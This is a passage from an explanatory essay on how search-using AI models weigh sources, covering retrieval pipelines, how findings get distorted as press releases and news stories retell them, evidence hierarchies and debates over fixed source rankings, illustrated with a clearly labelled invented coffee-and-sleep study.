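# Teaching AI models that search to judge source quality and second-hand distortion

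## How a model that searches comes to rely on a source

A retrieval-augmented model is a language model that fetches documents, by web search or from a fixed collection, and answers from them. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini do this when they search the web. A language model on its own has only what it learned in training, which ends at some date and leaves no reliable record of where each fact came from. Search gives it newer material and lets it attach links to its statements, but also makes its answer depend on which documents the search returns.

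A search on a scientific question often returns several versions of the same finding. Researchers publish a paper, their university's press office writes a press release about it, and reporters write stories from the release. Someone then condenses a story into a digest, which is a short retelling for a general audience, such as an explainer page, a newsletter item or a machine-written summary. Each writer can change the finding's strength, scope or meaning, and such a change is called secondary distortion. A model can treat all these versions alike, or it can use source weighting, which means giving some documents more influence on the answer than others because of where they come from.

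### From the question to the cited answer

The model first decides whether to search. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when it draws on stable knowledge, including the fundamentals of science. A question about whether coffee affects sleep could fall into either category. If the model answers from memory, no retrieved document influences the answer. Developers who build products on the model can use the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's question) to change when it searches, and they can cap the number of searches.

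If the model searches, it writes the queries itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes several ways to do this: rewording the question, splitting it into parts, adding related terms, or drafting a hypothetical answer and looking for documents that resemble it. Google's guide for website owners describes a "query fan-out", in which the model sends several related queries at once. A question about a lawn full of weeds might produce one query about the best herbicides and another about removing weeds without chemicals. The wording of a query affects which sources the search returns. "Afternoon coffee sleep loss" resembles a headline and will probably favour news stories, while "caffeine intake and sleep duration cohort" is closer to the language of papers. The user's phrasing also influences the results, usually without the user knowing it.

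The search provider then ranks pages from its index, the store of pages it has already collected. According to Google's guide, its AI answers use the same core ranking systems as ordinary Google Search. Publishers also have some control over what appears, since a page cannot appear unless Google has indexed it. In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google announced a test of a switch that lets owners keep their sites out of its AI answers. If a journal opted out, those answers would have to rely on other sites' accounts of its papers.

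Many systems add reranking, which reorders the retrieved documents by a second score before the model reads them. In the pipeline that *Agentic Large Language Models* describes, a slower and more accurate program scores the documents for relevance, or how well each one fits the question. A plain-language digest of a paper on coffee and sleep may fit a plainly worded question better than the paper does, and a pure relevance score would not penalize the digest for being second-hand. The pipeline then removes duplicates, but a paper and a news story about it share few sentences, so both could remain.

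Developers can override the ranking with lists of sites. OpenAI lets them name up to 100 domains to allow or up to 100 to block. A sample in its documentation, for a question about a diabetes drug, allows PubMed (an index of medical papers), a registry of clinical trials and three health agencies, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. This is the bluntest form of source weighting, because a blocked site has no influence, however good the page. A prompt can weight sources less strictly. Another of OpenAI's samples tells the model to prioritise reliable sources and gives a fairly mixed set of examples: peer-reviewed research, health organisations, regulators and drug companies' earnings reports.

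Present evidence suggests that these early steps have a large influence on which sources a model relies on. *Inspire* (2026) tests scientific literature search by giving a model a research problem with the solution removed and tracking its search for useful papers. The largest loss of relevant papers came before the model selected anything, because they never appeared in its results. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums to ten models from five providers and examined what the models cited. Differences between providers accounted for 96% of the variation in whether the cited sources were of a suitable kind, and larger models chose much the same kinds of source as smaller ones from the same provider. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the search system. That is plausible, but a provider also trains its models and writes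 their hidden instructions, and Seo and colleagues note that outsiders cannot see how the work is divided between the search system and the model.

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *SourceBench*, scoring cited pages on eight measures such as accuracy, freshness and the author's accountability. They paired DeepSeek models with different search tools, and a simpler model with a good tool beat one that reasons at length but had a worse tool. They do not conclude that the model is irrelevant. Of the twelve systems they compared, GPT-5 cited the most authoritative pages. They attribute this to some internal screening, but that is a guess, since they could not inspect the system.

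The model usually first receives a list of results with a snippet of a few lines under each. It can then open a page or answer without opening one. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) gave seven model configurations the same ten results per question, on facts that had changed since training. Depending on the model, between 2.6% and 76% of searches ended in an answer with no page opened. The rate also depends on the search set-up. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened no pages about 10% of the time with these fixed results and 54% of the time with its own built-in search. In one case, Luna searched once, got 18 results, opened none, and confirmed that Alex Chriss was chief executive of PayPal, citing the company's own site, although Enrique Lores had taken the job five months earlier.

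Answers from snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, against 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. This is only a correlation, since models may open pages more often for some kinds of question than for others. But Walters and colleagues also tested what happened when they put the right page into the prompt. On 50 claims about which club an athlete played for, one model's endorsements of the outdated claim fell from 14 to none. Their questions had short factual answers. A scientific finding probably loses more in a snippet, which has room for the main result but little for the limits of the study.

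A model that opens a page may not read all of it. OpenAI lets developers set how much text from the search results reaches the model. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) describes how Claude can go further by writing a small program that filters results before it reads them, "keeping only what's relevant and discarding the rest". Anthropic found that this raised scores by an average of 11% on two tests of searching for hard-to-find information. Filtering therefore clearly helps a model locate answers, but those tests do not measure whether caveats survive. A filter that kept only the lines mentioning coffee and sleep could easily drop the paragraph in which the researchers explain why their result might mislead.

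What a model learned in training competes with whatever text remains. In the comparison by Walters and colleagues, the small open model qwen3-8b endorsed the outdated claim in 8 of 49 cases, even with the correct page in its context.

Last, the model writes the answer and attaches citations. Google's developer documentation shows each citation tied to an exact stretch of the answer, with a link to a page. Anthropic adds up to 150 characters of the source's own text, roughly a sentence. A model often consults more pages than it cites. OpenAI's tool can return the full list, but only to developers who request it. Users see the links, but Seo and colleagues note that people rarely click them.

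### Primary and secondary sources

In science, a primary source is the document in which a finding was first reported, usually a research paper or an official dataset. A secondary source reports or combines findings first published elsewhere. UCLA Library's student tutorial *Primary Sources v. Secondary Sources* gives two examples of secondary sources, a news report about a discovery and an article that reviews all the research on a topic. The category is wide enough to include both a careless digest and a review that took a team of specialists two years.

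Whether a source is primary or secondary also depends on the question. Under Wikipedia's no original research policy, a source may be primary for one statement and secondary for another, and Ohio State University's *Types of Sources* likewise teaches that sources become primary through use. A university's press release is the best primary evidence of what the university told the public, but it is secondary for what the study found, because the press office is retelling someone else's work. Even within a research paper, the results section is primary for the new finding, while the opening pages are secondary for the earlier studies they summarise.

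So nobody can label a page "primary" or "secondary" for every use. A program that tags every journal article "primary" and every news story "secondary" will usually be right about new findings, but wrong when a model cites a paper for something its authors mention only in passing, or when the question is about the news coverage itself.

### An invented example: coffee and sleep

The following study and all the texts about it are invented. Researchers ask 2,400 adults aged 40 to 65 to wear sleep trackers for two weeks and to write down when they drink coffee. The study is observational, meaning the researchers do not assign anyone to drink coffee or avoid it. People who drink coffee after 3 p.m. sleep 20 minutes less on average. Coffee might be the cause. People who sleep badly might also drink more coffee to get through the afternoon, or long working hours might lead to both.

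A user asks, "Does coffee make you sleep less?" The table shows one sentence from each text and the answer a model would give if it relied only on that text and reported it accurately.

| Source | Sentence in the source | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | "Adults aged 40 to 65 who drank coffee after 3 p.m. slept 20 minutes less per night, on average, than those who did not; our design cannot show whether coffee was the cause." | Possibly. In one study, middle-aged adults who drank coffee after 3 p.m. slept about 20 minutes less, but coffee may not be the reason. |
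| Press release | "Drinking coffee in the afternoon cuts middle-aged adults' sleep by 20 minutes a night, our researchers have found." | Yes, in middle age. Afternoon coffee shortens sleep by about 20 minutes a night. |
| News story | "Your afternoon coffee is costing you 20 minutes of sleep every night, according to scientists." | Yes. Afternoon coffee costs you about 20 minutes of sleep a night. |
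| Digest | "Coffee harms sleep, so give it up and you will sleep longer." | Yes. Coffee harms sleep, and you will sleep longer if you give it up. |

The press office turned a correlation into a cause, which is exaggeration (a claim stronger than the paper's). The reporter then dropped the age group and addressed every reader, which is overgeneralisation (a claim about a wider group or setting than the study covered). The digest lacks the hour of day and the 20 minutes, and it includes advice that the researchers never gave. Real chains are rarely this tidy, but researchers have measured how often press offices and reporters make such changes.

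All four answers accurately report their sources, so a checker that compared each answer only with the page it cites would pass them all, including the last.

### Three ways to fail

That last answer relies on a poor source. The model repeats the digest correctly, but a digest is a weak basis for a health question. The answer lacks suitability, which means citing a source of a kind that can be relied on for the question asked. Seo and colleagues found a real case in a question about vitamin A in fish oil. All ten models reached the same conclusion, so a reader who saw only the answers could not have told them apart. But Anthropic's cited the US National Institutes of Health, while those of Google and Perplexity, an AI search company, cited marketing blogs.

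A model can also misreport a good source. Suppose it opens the coffee paper and writes, "Coffee after 3 p.m. cuts sleep by 20 minutes a night." The model has made the press office's mistake on its own. Better search results would not have prevented this, because the paper was the right source for the question. The problem is fidelity, meaning how well a sentence in the answer matches the cited page.

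The model may also cite a page that does not support its sentence. It might describe the coffee study exactly as the researchers do, including the caveat, but link to the digest, which omits both the 20 minutes and the caveat. The sentence is true, but the reader cannot confirm it from the link. This is an attribution error, a term that also covers missing citations and citations to the wrong source.

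Misreporting and attribution errors are hard to separate from outside, since in both cases the sentence doesn't match the cited page. Seo and colleagues score them together on a five-level scale of fidelity, but the scale does distinguish a claim that has lost a qualifier from one that is absent from the page. They separately score suitability and whether the page's purpose, such as selling something, fits what the user wanted. The share of citations that failed on all three was almost exactly what would be expected if the failures were unrelated. Products differ widely in how often they fail in each way, and a product that does well on one measure can do badly on another.

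Few people defend misreporting or wrong links, so the debate is mostly about which sources a model should prefer. One view is that it should use the original paper whenever it can, because each retelling may change the claim. Another is that it should prefer careful reviews and guidelines, because a single paper can mislead even when it is reported accurately. A third is that developers should not build in a fixed ranking of source types, because how much to trust a document depends on the question and the document itself.

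## The case for going to the original paper

The main argument for having a model use the original paper whenever it can is that retellings lose information. A writer who has only the paper to work from cannot know more about what the researchers found than the paper contains. Dropping or changing a detail makes the retelling worse, so on the question of what a study found, it can at best equal the paper.

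Information theory, the mathematics of communication, has a general version of this called the data processing inequality. Let X be what the researchers observed, Y their paper, and Z a press release that someone wrote from the paper alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I(X; Y) measures how much reading Y reduces uncertainty about X. Rewriting the paper cannot raise that figure, however skilful the writer, and neither can rewriting the press release.

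The inequality holds only if the writer has no other source. A reporter who phones the researchers may learn something they left out of the paper. Such additions can be valuable, but a model without the paper will struggle to tell them from embellishments. The inequality also doesn't account for how easily a reader can extract the information in a text, so a clear explainer may leave someone better informed than a paper they cannot follow. Finally, it covers only what the study found, and a single paper may be a poor guide to whether the finding is true.

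### How quickly a caveat disappears

Small losses add up along a chain of retellings. Suppose each writer keeps a given caveat with probability p, and nobody restores it once it is dropped. The chance that it survives n retellings is then pⁿ. If p is 70%, the caveat survives three retellings about 34% of the time.

| Chance that each writer keeps the caveat | After one retelling | After two | After three | After four |
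|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 34% | 24% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |

These rates are illustrative, and real ones will depend on the writer and the kind of caveat. The last column matters because the model's answer is itself a retelling. In the invented coffee study, the digest was the third retelling, after the press release and the news story, so an answer based on it is the fourth. If the model also keeps caveats 70% of the time, an answer based on the paper has a 70% chance of including the caveat, compared with 24% for an answer based on the digest.

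Most findings need more than one qualifier. The coffee result was limited to middle-aged adults and to coffee after 3 p.m., and the correlation might not be causal. If each qualifier has a 70% chance of surviving each retelling, the chance that all three survive three retellings is about 4%. This estimate assumes that the losses are independent, which they probably aren't, because a writer who keeps or drops one qualifier tends to do the same with the others. Accounts that keep all three qualifiers or none of them are therefore more likely than the estimate implies.

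Reading more retellings of a paper does not necessarily help. If ten reporters work from the same press release, and it leaves out the paper's caveat, a model could read all ten stories without finding the caveat. It might even treat their agreement as confirmation. The model would find the caveat by reading the paper itself.

### What only the paper contains

A paper also describes how the researchers chose their participants, what they measured, which other explanations they tried to rule out, and how uncertain the estimate is. Retellings seldom include these details. In the coffee study, the sleep figures from the trackers may be more reliable than the coffee times, which participants recorded themselves. A user who asks whether the researchers accounted for long working hours will probably need the methods section.

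Citing the paper also lets readers check an answer against its source. OpenAI's *deep research system card*, a safety document for a tool that searches at length and writes reports, lists links to sources "for verification" among its protections against invented claims. Jin and colleagues, whose SourceBench scores the pages that AI products cite, argue that users should be able to move easily from reading an answer to "auditing its provenance". A link to a news story allows only part of that audit, because it does not let readers confirm that the reporter was right. Citing the paper mostly benefits the minority of users who click on citations, such as doctors, journalists and other researchers.

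### What developers tell their models

Anthropic encountered this problem while building a research system in which one model directs several others that search in parallel. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), it reported that early versions kept choosing content farms, sites that mass-produce pages to rank well in search, over better sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs and some personal blogs. Anthropic added rules about source quality to the prompts and reported that this helped. It also used an LLM judge (a language model that scores other models' output), partly to check whether the system had chosen primary sources over lower-quality secondary ones. This criterion is milder than always preferring papers, because it leaves room for good secondary sources.

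Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from the model, is more general. It tells Claude to use good judgement about the material it receives, for example by trusting a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, and by being sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for its models, is similarly broad. On factual questions, it calls for "evidence-based information from reliable sources", with emphasis on the positions with the strongest scientific support, and for citations "when appropriate". OpenAI has since revised the document twice. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the main changes concerned teenage users, questions based on false premises, and clarity about what a model can do.

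These instructions should steer a model away from a content farm. They help it much less in choosing between a paper and a competent news story about it, since both could count as reliable.

OpenAI even favours a retelling in one of its worked examples, where a user asks for the population of Paraguay. The approved answer, which follows a web search, is 6,972,807 as of January 2025, from Worldometer, a statistics site that reworks United Nations data. The rejected answer is 6,109,644, from the 2022 national census, and OpenAI objects that this is probably out of date. But the figures differ by about 860,000 people, or 14%, far more than two or three years of ordinary growth could explain, so the census and the UN estimate evidently conflict. A model that traced both numbers to their origins might notice this and tell the user, instead of reporting Worldometer's seven-digit figure with no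 sign of a dispute.

### Rankings in tests of search

Researchers who build tests for these systems state the preference for originals more openly. Jin and colleagues score each cited page from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy. A page gets a 5 if it supports its claims with primary sources, which they describe as "Gov, Edu, Science", and a 4 if it fits the consensus and cites secondary sources such as news. A plausible page without links gets a 3.

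This measure is cruder than the information-loss argument requires. "Edu" describes a type of institution, so a university's press release would fit it as well as its dataset. The score also depends on what a page links to, so a digest could score well by linking to a paper that it misreports.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPWEB-BENCH*, give models long research tasks about industries, with questions such as a Chinese carmaker's gross profit per vehicle. They label every source behind their reference answers with one of four levels. Company filings, official disclosures and final regulations come first. Research with published methods and formal statistical datasets come second, reputable media and brokers' reports third, and informal or unverified sources last. Research ranks below filings because most of the questions are about companies, and a company's revenue first appears in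 its filings. Xie and colleagues say the labels record where information was disclosed and are not a quality score.

They also reward models for admitting when a figure can't be found. If no authoritative source discloses it, a model gets full marks for answering "not available" and explaining why, and no marks for a precise number. This follows from the case for originals, because the fact that many articles give a figure is not a good reason to repeat it if nobody can find who measured it.

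### Practical objections

Many journals charge for access, and a model generally has to respect that. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks to see a news article and the model replies that it can't bypass paywalls. The same limit would apply to a journal. Often a free copy is available elsewhere, such as a preprint (a version posted before peer review) or a manuscript in a university's repository. These can differ from the published paper, sometimes because reviewers made the authors soften a claim, so the model should cite the version it read.

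Where no free copy exists, the abstract is usually still available, but it is a weaker substitute than it looks. An abstract is the authors' short retelling of their paper, and like a search snippet it can omit important limits. The coffee study's abstract might well include the 20 minutes and leave out the self-recorded coffee times. The information-loss argument favours an abstract over a news story written from it, but not over a long article by a reporter who read the whole paper, because the abstract and the article are each one step from the full text. A model that reads only the abstract and cites the paper also implies to the user that it has read more than it has.

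Another objection is that papers are too technical. A user who asks whether coffee affects sleep may get nothing from a link to a page of regression tables, and the model may misread the tables too. Results from Xie and colleagues give this some support. Only 12–14% of the errors that nine models made came from failing to find information, while over 70% came from failing to work out an answer from the evidence or to handle conflicting and missing evidence. Part of that gap may come from the test's design, since only one question in eight asks for a value that a primary document states outright. But even on those questions, GPT-5.5, the best performer overall, scored just 38%. Newer models have since come out, and the test used company accounts rather than scientific papers, but finding the right document is clearly only part of what a model has to do.

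The usual advice is for a model to read an explainer to learn what a term means, rely on the paper for what the researchers found, and link to both. This seems right to me in principle for most questions, though it means reading two documents instead of one.

Reading a paper in full is also slow, since it can be ten times as long as a news story about it. Developers have commercial reasons to save that time. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of one of its models after observing that users prefer faster responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* suggests telling the model to settle a query in the "fewest useful tool loops", meaning rounds of searching or reading, and to answer as soon as it has "useful evidence and citations" for its factual claims. In the same sample instruction, correctness still comes before saving rounds. Even so, a model that had found only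 the coffee digest could reasonably conclude that it had evidence and a citation, and stop.

The extra searching and reading is easier to justify when one document supports many claims. Xie and colleagues allow 200 tool calls and 30 minutes for a task with 64 answers, or about three calls and 28 seconds per answer. That would be tight if every answer needed its own documents, but their reference answers draw on an average of only 22 distinct pages per task. For a single everyday question, going to the original may add only one search and one page.

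### Tracing a claim before repeating it

A rule that accounts for these objections would require a model to trace a finding to its original study before repeating it, but not to read papers for every question. When a page reports a finding, the model would look for the study's title, authors or link, open the study, and check that the two accounts match, especially on the group of people studied, the size of the effect and the strength of the claim. If they differ, the model would follow the paper.

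With the coffee digest, the model would find the study behind "Coffee harms sleep" and see the age range and the caveat about cause. It could correct the digest's main errors without reading every page, but it should read the methods and limitations as well as the abstract.

A model tracing a finding may reach the introduction of a later paper, which is only a secondary source, so it has to continue to the paper by the researchers who collected the data. If it meets a paywall or a dead link, it should cite the page it read and show that the information is second-hand, for example by writing "according to a news report on the study". OpenAI already suggests the wording "If my sources are correct" when doubt about the sources matters to the user. If the model finds no study behind a claim that "studies show" something, it should leave the claim out or tell the user that it could not find the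 evidence.

How far a model should trace a claim back to its source can depend on the stakes. OpenAI asks its models to take more care about uncertainty when a mistake could do serious harm, and the same principle would justify more tracing for a question about a drug dose than for one about the history of espresso.

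## The case for reviews and guidelines over single papers

Tracing a claim to its original paper protects users from bad retellings, but the paper's results can also be wrong. A model could report the coffee study accurately and still mislead the user if the 20-minute difference was a fluke. Some people therefore want models to prefer certain secondary sources. The main ones are systematic reviews, in which researchers use a stated method to find and assess all the studies on a question, and guidelines, in which expert bodies turn such evidence into recommendations.

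A reviewer with 30 papers on coffee has 30 sets of observations, so a good review can be a better guide to whether coffee shortens sleep than any single paper, even though it omits most of the papers' detail. The data processing inequality doesn't count against reviews and guidelines, because it applies to a writer who has only one paper.

### Wikipedia's rules

Wikipedia's editors need no credentials, so its rules limit how much they can interpret research themselves. Under its "no original research" policy, articles should rely mainly on published secondary sources. Editors may use a primary source for plain descriptive statements that any educated reader could verify, but interpretations must come from a secondary source. The policy also treats a primary source as generally the best source for its own contents, which is the main argument for using originals.

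The rules for medicine are stricter. The October 2020 version of Wikipedia's medical sourcing guideline, *Identifying reliable sources (medicine)*, tells editors generally not to use primary sources for biomedical claims. It allows exceptions for results such as a large trial with a surprising outcome, if the article presents the result as a single study. One of its examples is a large study that found neither selenium nor vitamin E reduced the risk of prostate cancer. Once reviews have covered the subject, editors can drop "a study found" and state the conclusion as fact. If no review appears within a reasonable time, they should remove the finding.

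One reason to prefer reviews and guidelines is that many laboratory results fail when other scientists repeat the work. The guideline cites Bayer, whose scientists could replicate only about 20–25% of the prominent studies they examined, and Amgen, whose scientists confirmed 6 of 53. Both companies were checking early-stage research for drug development, so these rates are weak evidence about large clinical trials. Wiki Education's *Why these sourcing requirements?*, a training page for new editors, adds that scientists disprove or ignore much research without anyone marking the papers. A model that opens such a paper will usually find its original confident claims unchanged.

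### What each level of evidence guards against

Doctors rank types of study by how well they protect against error. *Biostatistics for Evidence‐Based Medicine*, a review for clinicians, gives the usual order: systematic reviews of randomised trials, then single trials, then observational studies such as cohort studies. Wikipedia's guideline puts expert opinion that lacks supporting evidence at the bottom.

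| Type of evidence | How it works | What it guards against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic review of randomised trials | Researchers find, assess and often combine the trials on a question | A fluke in one trial, or a writer picking convenient studies | The trials may share a flaw, or some may be unpublished |
| Randomised trial | Researchers assign people to treatments by chance | Differences between the groups that existed before treatment | The trial may be too small, or its participants unlike the user |
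| Cohort study | Researchers follow people who made their own choices | Reliance on a few memorable cases | Something else about those people may explain the result |
| Expert opinion | Specialists draw on their training and experience | A layperson's basic misunderstandings | Memory is selective, and experts have habits and interests |

Because the coffee study is observational, long working hours might explain its result. A trial could randomly assign people to drink coffee or decaf after 3 p.m. Long hours would then be about equally common in both groups. If neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was drinking decaf, expectations couldn't explain a difference either. A review of several such trials would show whether 20 minutes was a typical result.

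The order also depends on what the doctor wants to know. *The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence* (Howick, Chalmers and colleagues, 2011) ranks evidence separately for questions such as how common a condition is and whether a treatment helps. A trial of sleeping pills, for example, can't show how many people have insomnia. Users of the table can lower a study's level if the study is badly run, imprecise or a poor match for the question, and raise it if the effect is very large. Oxford CEBM (2011), which published the table, describes it as a short-cut to the "likely best evidence" for someone with minutes or hours to decide. A model answering a user is in a similar position, though the centre also warns that no ranking works without judgement.

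### Why one positive result is weak evidence

The statistical argument for reviews is largely due to Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. He calculates the chance that a statistically significant finding is true, which he calls its positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

Here R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those researchers test, 1 − β is a study's power (its chance of detecting a real effect), and α is its chance of a positive result when there is no effect.

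Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. With 50% power, they detect 50 of the 100 real effects. With a 5% significance threshold, they also get 45 positive results from the 900 false hypotheses. That makes 95 positive results, of which 50, or 53%, are true. A model that reported these positive results accurately but presented them as fact would be wrong almost half the time.

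Ioannidis also gives versions of the formula for biased research and for several teams testing the same hypothesis. The table uses the numbers above and extends his reasoning to a second study.

| What is known | Chance that the effect is real |
|---|---|
| One study is positive | 53% |
| One study is positive, and bias turns 10% of would-be negative results into positive ones | 30% |
| Five teams tested the effect, and at least one got a positive result | 32% |
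| Two independent studies are both positive | 92% |
| Two independent studies are both positive, with the same 10% bias in each | 62% |

Bias lowers the figure from 53% to 30% because most of the results that would have been negative come from false hypotheses. Of the 855 false hypotheses that would have tested negative, bias makes about 86 positive. Together with the original 45, that makes about 131 false positives, compared with 55 true ones.

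The five-team case matters most for search. Even if the effect doesn't exist, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five teams will report it. That team's paper may attract the most news coverage and rank highest. A model that traces the news back to the paper will still miss the other four results, which a reviewer would look for.

*Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links that researchers had studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently.

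The 53% depends on assumed inputs, and some research does much better. Ioannidis estimates that a positive result from a well-run, adequately powered trial is true about 85% of the time if the treatment had an even chance of working beforehand. For exploratory observational research, which probably includes the coffee study, he estimates about 20%, assuming good power and one true relationship for every ten false ones.

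Statisticians dispute Ioannidis's model. Goodman and Greenland (2007) agree that false claims are more common than many people suspect. But they argue that his assumptions prevent any study, or even a meta-analysis (which pools several studies), from providing strong evidence, so his "proof" is partly circular. Ioannidis (2007) replied that in his examples the chance that a finding is true ranges from 0.1% to 85%, depending on the type of research. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, later dropped the assumption that every hypothesis is simply true or false. In their simulations, false positives remained common when unlikely hypotheses were combined with low statistical power, bias and selective publication. The exact percentages therefore deserve little trust, but the case for checking a single result against other studies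 doesn't depend on them.

### The right source depends on the question

Seo and colleagues judge a source's suitability against the question asked, because different questions need different sources. Someone who asks whether to take vitamin E to prevent cancer needs a guideline or a review, while someone who asks what one trial of vitamin E found needs that trial's paper. For a question about why a printer stopped working after an update, the best source may be the manual or a forum thread in which someone fixed the same fault.

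Different claims in one answer can need different kinds of source. Wikipedia's guideline gives the invented example of Dr Foster's Magic Purple Pills. The claim that the pills cure everything needs strong medical sources, but an ordinary reliable source is enough for their colour or the year they went on sale. A model that applied the medical rule to every sentence would waste effort and might reject the company's website even as a source for the launch date.

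### Medical systems that grade their sources

Several teams have built versions of the evidence hierarchy into medical systems. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence-Based Medicine to Knowledge Graph*, did so for sports rehabilitation. They read the abstract of each document in their collection and gave it a grade: A for guidelines and expert consensus, B for systematic reviews and meta-analyses, C for randomised trials, D for cohort studies and E for everything else. Their system then ranks passages by

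r = a·s + u

where s is the passage's relevance to the question, a is a scaling factor, and u is an adjustment for its grade. The adjustment is zero for grade A and can only stay level or fall with each lower grade. A guideline will therefore tend to beat a cohort study of similar relevance, but a much more relevant cohort study can still come first. The system learns the size of the adjustments from examples. Zhang and colleagues fixed the order in advance, however, so it could never learn to favour a cohort study over an equally relevant trial.

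On 327 test questions, grading increased the share of top-ranked passages that both supported the answer and had a grade of A or B, from 36% to 47%. That increase follows almost directly from the adjustment's design, so the effect on the answers is more informative. The full system found 81% of the reference passages, against 64–74% for five other systems. But when Zhang and colleagues removed the grading step, that figure fell by only 0.2 percentage points, and the answers' faithfulness to the retrieved text fell by 0.1. The score for matching details such as the patient group and treatment fell from 78.8% to 76.8%. Most of the system's advantage therefore came from its other parts. Grading might matter more on the open web, since this collection consisted of research literature and pages from authoritative organisations, with few poor sources to rank lower.

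In *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give quality tiers to the model itself. Their software extracts short statements from Chinese diabetes guidelines and labels each one "core", "extended" or "exploratory". They prompt the model to rely mainly on core statements and not to present exploratory ones as definite. Compared with the same model answering from memory, the share of answers that missed required knowledge fell from 16.3% to 5.3%, and the share that contradicted the reference evidence fell from 16.3% to 2.7%. Two clinicians who didn't know which system wrote each answer rated the full system 4.68 out of 5, against 4.21.

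The labels probably account for little of this. Retrieval without quality scores had already cut omissions to 8.3%, and using the scores to rank statements cut them to 5.0%. Adding the labels to the prompt then reduced contradictions from 4.7% to 2.7%, or from about 14 answers to 8, which could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The tiers also reflect how reliably the software extracted a statement from a guideline, not the strength of the research behind it. So Hu and colleagues tested whether a model can use quality labels, but not whether it should prefer reviews to papers.

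Developers don't agree on the tiers, either. Zhang and colleagues put expert consensus in the top grade with guidelines. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) puts consensus statements in a second tier and textbooks in a third, and its developers acknowledge that their tiers are not a validated grading system. *Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science* (2026) describes a chatbot for doctors treating long COVID that always searches eight expert guidance documents and, by default, also searches individual studies. For some trials, it shows how certain the evidence is for each outcome. This seems a better design than a strict ranking, because a doctor can see both the consensus and newer results that might change it.

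### Where reviews fail

According to Wikipedia's guideline, newer work in active fields has often superseded a review after about five years. Other fields have no review or guideline yet. Zhang and colleagues give the example of exercise for children recovering from heart surgery, where most of the evidence was observational and authoritative guidelines appeared only recently. Before then, a model that accepted only guidelines might have used one written for adults.

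Reviews also vary in quality. Narrative reviews, in which an expert surveys a field without a fixed method for choosing studies, are more open to bias than systematic ones. Guidelines can conflict, as those of the World Health Organization and the American Heart Association have on salt.

Even a careful review can repeat the errors of the studies it pools. If 20 observational studies of coffee all fail to account for working hours, combining them gives a more precise estimate of the same misleading difference. Ioannidis warns that a meta-analysis of small, inconclusive studies is probably false when at most one tested relationship is true for every three that are false. *Effectiveness of Pilates exercise in treating people with chronic low back pain* describes how Australia's national hierarchy addresses this problem: a review ranks only as high as the weakest study design it includes. A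 model following that rule would have to check which designs a review included, because the words "systematic review" in the title wouldn't be enough.

### Where the two cases conflict

The arguments for original papers and for reviews both rule out press releases and digests as evidence. According to Wikipedia's guideline, news stories overstate certainty and often follow press releases uncritically. Under the same guideline, editors should not cite a paper after reading only the abstract, which may present the results too favourably.

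The two cases conflict when a new paper contradicts a review. Wikipedia bars editors from using primary sources to debunk secondary ones, which stops them from overturning a settled conclusion with a study they favour. A model shouldn't copy that rule exactly, because a user may want to know about the new result. Usually it should lead with the review and describe the paper as a single study that disagrees. But if the paper reports a trial larger than all those in the review combined, the review may be the weaker source.

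When no review exists, an encyclopedia can leave a finding out until someone writes one, but a person deciding whether to have a coffee this afternoon can't wait. The model can still tell them that one observational study of middle-aged adults found a link, and that coffee may not be the cause.

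## The case against a built-in ranking of sources

A developer who sets a rule favouring either original papers or reviews has to decide in advance which kinds of document deserve more trust. Critics object to any fixed ranking that applies regardless of the question, whether it comes from training, a prompt or a list of approved sites. They want the model to judge each text on its merits and let the user decide whom to trust.

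Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, study how models choose between conflicting sources. In their ethics statement, they write that "there exists no perfect, context-free source hierarchy" for developers to align models to. But they consider trust in institutions generally good, so they are not asking models to ignore sources altogether.

### Judging the claim instead of the speaker

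A source's type indicates only how accurate such documents are on average, and a model can often judge a document better by examining it. If a coffee company's blog accurately reports the invented sleep study, the company's commercial interest doesn't make the report false. That interest is a good reason to check the blog against the paper, but after checking, the model no longer needs to guess the blog's accuracy from the publisher's name.

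Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more believable on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A rule that ranks newspapers above individuals would favour *Pravda*. The developer could add an exception for experts, then another for experts speaking outside their field, but after enough exceptions the ranking would depend on the question, as the critics wanted.

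This argument is weaker when the model can't check the claim. The coffee digest has no methods section to assess, and a fraudulent paper can describe excellent methods. In those cases the publisher's record may be the best evidence available.

### Institutions and people with direct knowledge

Rankings tend to put institutions at the top. Schuster and colleagues point out that outside interests can lobby and capture institutions, and that institutions often reproduce society's inequalities of race and gender. On those subjects, they argue, people from marginalised groups can be more credible than the official view that drowns them out.

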